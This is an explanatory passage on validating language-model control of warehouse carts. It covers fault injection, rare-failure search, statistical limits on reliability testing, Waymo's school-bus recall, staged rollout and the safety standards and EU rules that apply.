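In manufacturing, there is little evidence on whether language models can meet deadlines. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt reviewed work up to August 2026 and found that it doesn't yet show language models matching specially trained controllers under strict real-time and safety requirements. They don't conclude that this is impossible. A study that doesn't enforce a deadline can't show whether language models can do it.

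The cart's team can check its simulator for errors by driving a real cart through perhaps 50 situations and reproducing each one in simulation. If the real cart stops 20 centimetres later than the simulated one, the team should correct the simulator before running 299 hours in it.

### Injecting delays and faults

Some faults are too rare to wait for, so the team should cause them on purpose:

| Fault | How to inject it | What the cart should do |
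| --- | --- | --- |
| Late answer | Hold the answer back for 1, 3 or 10 seconds | Brake when the plan expires and discard the old answer |
| Lost calls | Drop one, two or five calls in a row | Stop, then recover without a restart |
| Cut-off answer | Delete the second half | Reject it in the format check |
| Frozen camera | Repeat one image with new timestamps | Detect the conflict with the distance sensor |
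| Wrong distance | Add 0.3 metres to every reading | Keep its distance with the margin it has left |

The frozen camera is the hardest of these to detect, because its images have fresh timestamps and pass a check on their age. Covering or degrading a camera can also greatly reduce the model's performance. In the PhAIL tests, the VLA GR00T lost 22 percentage points when a camera was blocked. Noisy and missing images also reduced the scores of leading language models on RoboColiseum.

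The effect of a fault depends partly on when it happens. Losing the connection to the model in an empty aisle is harmless, but losing it halfway across a forklift lane may not be. Crossing the lane takes 2.7 seconds, so 27 simulated runs can test a lost connection at every tenth of a second. Faults also occur together. An overloaded network can delay the model's answer and the camera image at the same time, and testing each delay separately won't show their combined effect.

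An injected fault contributes to the failure rate in proportion to how often it really occurs:

contribution = frequency of the fault × share of injected faults that cause a failure

If the connection drops once in 200 hours and 2% of the simulated drops end in a collision, dropped connections cause one collision in 10,000 hours. The team can measure the 2% in an afternoon, but it has to get the frequency of drops from the warehouse's own network logs, and that number is usually less certain.

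### Searching for rare failures

Most random tests cover situations the cart handles easily. A search program can instead vary the position of a ladder, the lighting and the speed of a person walking, keep the combinations that bring the cart closest to a collision, and vary those further. Within a few hundred runs, it may find a collision that would occur once in a million random tests.

To turn the number of failures found this way into a failure rate, the team still has to work out how often such scenes occur on real trips. The program selects scenes that are likely to cause failures, so 50 collisions in 1,000 searched scenes doesn't mean that 5% of real trips end in a collision.

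Splitting a rare failure into more common stages gives both the failures and a rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 simulated approaches to a blind corner bring the cart within half a metre of somebody, which is 1%. The team restarts the simulation 10,000 times from those 100 close calls, with different sensor noise, latencies and footsteps, and 20 restarts end in contact, or 0.2%. The estimated rate is

1% × 0.2% = 1 in 50,000 approaches

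Finding 20 contacts directly would have taken about a million approaches. The restarts share only 100 starting points, so the uncertainty is larger than it would normally be with 20 contacts. The method also misses failures that don't begin with a close call. A cart can drive to the wrong shelf without coming near anybody, so wrong-shelf failures need a different first stage, such as the first moment when the cart's recorded location doesn't match a floor marker.

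Once the team has repaired a failure, the scenes that exposed it belong in the regression tests and no longer count towards the failure rate. Passing them shows that the repair works in those scenes. If a team repairs every failure and reruns the same 299 hours until no failures remain, the rule of three no longer applies, because the team has tuned the cart to those hours. The final estimate needs 299 new hours that nobody used for repairs, with the same model version, prompt and guards that the cart will use on its first day of work.

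## Deciding whether to launch

If the cart completes 299 simulated hours without an error, its team can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of hours contain an error. The manager still has to decide whether that rate is low enough for the number of carts that will be working.

Suppose a cart has one serious failure, such as running into a person, per 10,000 hours of driving. A trial with one cart driving 20 hours a day would last 500 days on average before its first serious failure. A company running 500 carts for the same hours would have about one a day.

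### The case for measuring first

A simulator can give a company at least some information about its carts' failure rate before anyone is hurt. A company that launches first and fixes problems later will also learn the rate eventually, but through injuries to people in the aisles, who usually have no say in whether the carts are used.

The rate also determines how good the guards and the fallback controller must be. Suppose the company accepts at most one collision with a person in ten years, during which its fleet drives 36.5 million hours. If the model gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours, the guards may miss only 1 in 365,000 of them. If it gives one once in 10,000 hours, they may miss 1 in 3,650. By the rule of three, demonstrating a miss rate of 1 in 3,650 takes about 11,000 prepared commands without a miss, or three hours at one command a second. Demonstrating 1 in 365,000 takes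 about 1.1 million, or nearly 13 days.

Counts made after launch leave out failures that nobody notices. A worker will report a cart that hits them, but probably not one that passes ten centimetres behind their back. In a simulator, the software has the position of every cart and worker, so it can count every close call.

A company can estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing two sources. Suppose staff report 12 close calls in a month and a search of the position logs finds 20, including 8 that staff also reported. The search therefore found two thirds of the incidents that staff reported. If it also found two thirds of all incidents, there were 30 in total, and both sources missed 6 of them. The true number is higher if the two sources tend to miss the same incidents.

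The team also needs a baseline to judge later changes. If the carts touch shelves six times in the month after a new prompt, the team can't tell whether the prompt made them worse without an earlier count taken the same way.

### The case against relying on tests

A simulator contains only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment. They knew of no way to predict it in one environment from measurements in another. For example, a warehouse that starts storing mirrors becomes a different environment for a model that relies on cameras.

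Test results also become outdated. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a team that spent 300 days testing one version would finish long after the provider had released a newer one.

Delaying a launch can also lead to deaths if the new system would replace something more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk to patients.

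The most serious objection is that no practical test can demonstrate a very low failure rate. Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine running day and night. The requirement isn't excessive, because according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure within 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

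In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

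Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. For six experimental programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 93 million hours. If the versions fail on the same inputs, it could be wrong about once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than independence would predict. The language model's votes in the Towers of Hanoi test had the same problem.

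Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a clean test is worth to somebody with no other information about the program. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, then

chance of another *t* hours without a failure = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%.

Repairs don't solve this, because a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. The team therefore needs another long run without failures before it can trust the repaired program. The benefit of each repair also shrinks, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one system's test record, after 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time up to that point. After 130 failures, it was only 1/70.

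In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. They found that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Even with aggressive testing, the fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

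Fleets have since become much larger. *Investigation PE25013*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, states that the robotaxi company Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a comparison with that rate would need about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo could drive the other 200 million in about two years. But it would do so with cars already in service, so safety still could not be demonstrated this way before launch.

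### What a test can rule out

A test far too short to certify an excellent system can still reject a poor one, because poor systems fail sooner. If the cart has a serious failure once every 1,000 hours on average, a 3,000-hour test has a 95% chance of including at least one. A hundred simulated carts could complete that test in 30 hours.

Common failures are also easier to measure than rare ones. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, Bishop (2016) replied to the RAND study that a developer could count crashes instead of deaths. He estimated from RAND's graph that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year.

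Bishop's argument depends on crashes being no deadlier than they are now. He supports this by noting that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, but the cart has no equivalent. A model that never steers the cart into a shelf may still fail to recognise a crouching person, so contacts with objects are only a rough guide to contacts with people.

Slow loops are much easier to test than fast ones. Suppose a language model sets a building's heating targets once an hour, and the owner wants at most one serious mistake in a million hours. Testing for that takes three million decisions. If each decision takes three seconds, 100 simulated buildings running in parallel could finish them in 25 hours. The cart makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so testing it to the same target would take 10.8 billion decisions. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could demonstrate very high reliability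 for a slow enough system, but note that engineers don't usually call such systems real-time.

Counting alone can't show that the cart almost never hurts anyone. *Design for Validation* recommends designing a system so that its reliability doesn't directly depend on anything that engineers can't determine accurately. One example is how often a language model gives dangerous commands in unfamiliar situations. If separate code always brakes in time, whatever the model commands, an engineer can prove that it does, and the model's error rate no longer matters for that hazard. The proof still needs assumptions about the sensors, the brakes and how fast people walk, but the team can measure all of these.

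Limiting the model's authority makes the proof easier. If the model can only suggest routes and lower the speed limit, the engineer doesn't have to consider what it might do with the brakes. The cyber security agencies advise that industrial plants should always be able to revert to conventional automation, which depends on a similar separation.

The argument fails if the model and the fallback can fail together. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably include no joint failure. Anyone who took this as evidence that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. The cart's braking code should therefore have its own distance sensor and processor.

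Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a proof applies to a description of the machine, and worn brakes or a wet floor can make that description wrong. A verified fallback therefore also needs regular physical tests.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 robotaxis because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. The recall is a well-documented example of a developer finding a fault after launch. The fault was in a learned driving system, not a language model, so it provides no evidence of how often language models fail.

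Waymo describes the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature that kept the cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses had not caused the problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

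| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| 22 September | First known incident, which Waymo's monitoring picks up |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all the cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. At two million miles a week, the cars drove about 16 million miles between the first known incident and the end of the repair, or roughly 1.3 million miles per citation. An ordinary road test would have needed about four million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one citation. Testing school-bus stops directly would have taken far less driving. If the fault appeared in 1 stop in 100, 300 simulated stops would have had a 95% chance of revealing it.

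Monitoring after launch worked fairly well at first, since Waymo found the cause within weeks. It also helped that cameras on the buses recorded the violations that Austin's schools reported to the police (Education Week, 2026). Few machines have an independent camera recording them when they are likely to fail.

The repair was less successful. Waymo had validated the fix before installing it and believed its cars now handled these stops better than human drivers. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents had happened after the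 date Waymo gave for completing the repair. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from US accident investigators, describes a Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a bus on 12 January. The car's software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was picking up students. Testing the driving software alone would not have exposed this failure, because it depended on the assistant's answer.

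The Waymo case supports retesting for known hazards after every release, even when the change seems unrelated to them. It also supports the critics, because Waymo's validation didn't prevent further incidents. It can't show how useful testing is overall, because faults that Waymo caught before release don't lead to recalls.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. The team gives the model a little more authority at a time and decides beforehand what would make it stop. For the carts, the plan might be:

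| Stage | What the model may do | Start when | Stop when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow mode | Nothing, while the old code drives and the software records the model's answers | All 299 simulated hours are free of errors | Answers are late or wrong more often than in simulation |
| Advice to an operator | Suggest a detour that a worker can refuse | Two weeks in shadow mode confirm the simulated results | Workers accept bad suggestions |
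| Limited authority | Direct one cart at up to 0.5 m/s in an area closed to people | The guards stop 11,000 prepared unsafe commands | The cart touches anything, or an unsafe command gets through |
| Small fleet | Direct 5 carts, then 50, at normal speed | The single cart completes 500 hours without contact | A cart touches a person, or contacts with objects exceed the old code's rate |
| Full use | Direct all 500 carts | The small fleet completes 30,000 hours without a serious failure | The same limits as for the small fleet |

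Shadow mode tests the model on real measurements and the real network at no risk, but it isn't a closed-loop test, because the old code still controls the cart.

Advice to an operator is safe only if the operator checks it. The team can test whether operators do this by occasionally inserting a bad suggestion, such as a detour through a closed aisle, and counting how often they accept it. Software should stop the cart from following these test suggestions. The January incident in Austin showed that a person can also give a wrong answer to a simple question.

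The small fleet has to grow gradually. Five carts working 20 hours a day drive 3,000 hours in 30 days. Even if they have no serious failures in that time, the true rate could still be one in 1,000 hours, and 500 carts would then have ten a day. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance that all 500 get through their first day without a serious failure is 3,000/13,000, or 23%. This estimate is too pessimistic for a team with good simulated results and a verified fallback, but a company that goes straight from 5 carts to 500 is relying almost entirely on the simulations and the fallback.

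Fifty carts can drive 30,000 hours in the next 30 days. If they have no serious failures, the upper limit on the serious failure rate would fall to about one in 10,000 hours, which still allows one a day in full use. The final stage therefore depends mainly on the fallback, and the purpose of running the small fleet is to expose mistakes in the assumptions behind that fallback.

A stop rule also needs somebody with the authority to apply it, preferably not the person responsible for the launch date. All the carts run the same software, so a fault in one is probably present in the others. The team should be able to switch every cart to the old code at once, and should practise doing so before it has to.

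### Testing again after a change

Waymo's fault came from a new prediction method interacting with an older feature. Tests of the changed part alone can miss such an interaction, so the team should repeat tests of the whole loop. How many it needs depends on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New model version | New simulated hours, shadow mode and the small fleet |
| New prompt, tools or reasoning effort | Simulated hours and shadow mode, then a few carts |
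| New guard or fallback code | The proof, the prepared unsafe commands and the simulated hours |
| New camera, brakes or computer | Physical stopping tests, latency measurements and a check of the simulator, then the simulated hours |
| New warehouse layout or goods | Simulated hours in the new conditions, then a few carts on site |

A series of successful updates is only limited evidence that the next one will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. For somebody with no other information, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If five model updates have passed every test, the sixth has a 6/7 chance of passing and about a 14% chance of failing. The formula assumes that each update is much like the earlier ones, which may be optimistic when a provider replaces the whole model.

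Separating the fallback from the model also reduces retesting when the model changes. If the team has proved the braking code safe for every possible command, the proof still holds with a new model, so the team mainly has to retest for wrong routes, delays and unnecessary stops. It needs a new proof if the brakes change, even if the model stays the same.

### What the rules require

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems. Its publisher, IEC (2022), notes that safety regulators use international standards as a basis for what is reasonable. The standard assigns each safety function, such as stopping before the cart reaches a person, one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that work continuously or more than once a year, each level permits a range of dangerous failures per hour:

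| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed to show the upper limit | Time with 500 carts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 82 years |

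The last two columns come from the rule of three and aren't part of the standard. The company's limit of one collision in 36.5 million hours falls within SIL 3. The whole fleet would have to drive for a month to establish even SIL 1, so a small trial isn't enough for any of these levels.

In addition to such trials, the standard relies on requirements for the development process and for redundancy. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly for SIL 4, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability with such tests. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that standards are unlikely to make measuring software reliability an explicit objective, because it isn't practical in every case. A team that only follows a standard may therefore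 miss a chance to reduce risk by measuring reliability where possible.

According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the EU's AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before selling them or putting them into service. The article doesn't set the thresholds, which only have to suit the system's purpose. Developers must also keep reviewing the risks throughout the system's life, using data from monitoring after launch.

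As of December 2026, this duty doesn't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in water, gas and electricity supply. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the duty starts on 2 August 2028. Systems of a type already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

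The carts would come under different rules, because the same regulation moved machinery out of the part of the Act where Article 9 applies directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover high-risk AI that serves as a safety component. A model that only chooses detours might not count as a safety component, provided its failure can't endanger anybody.
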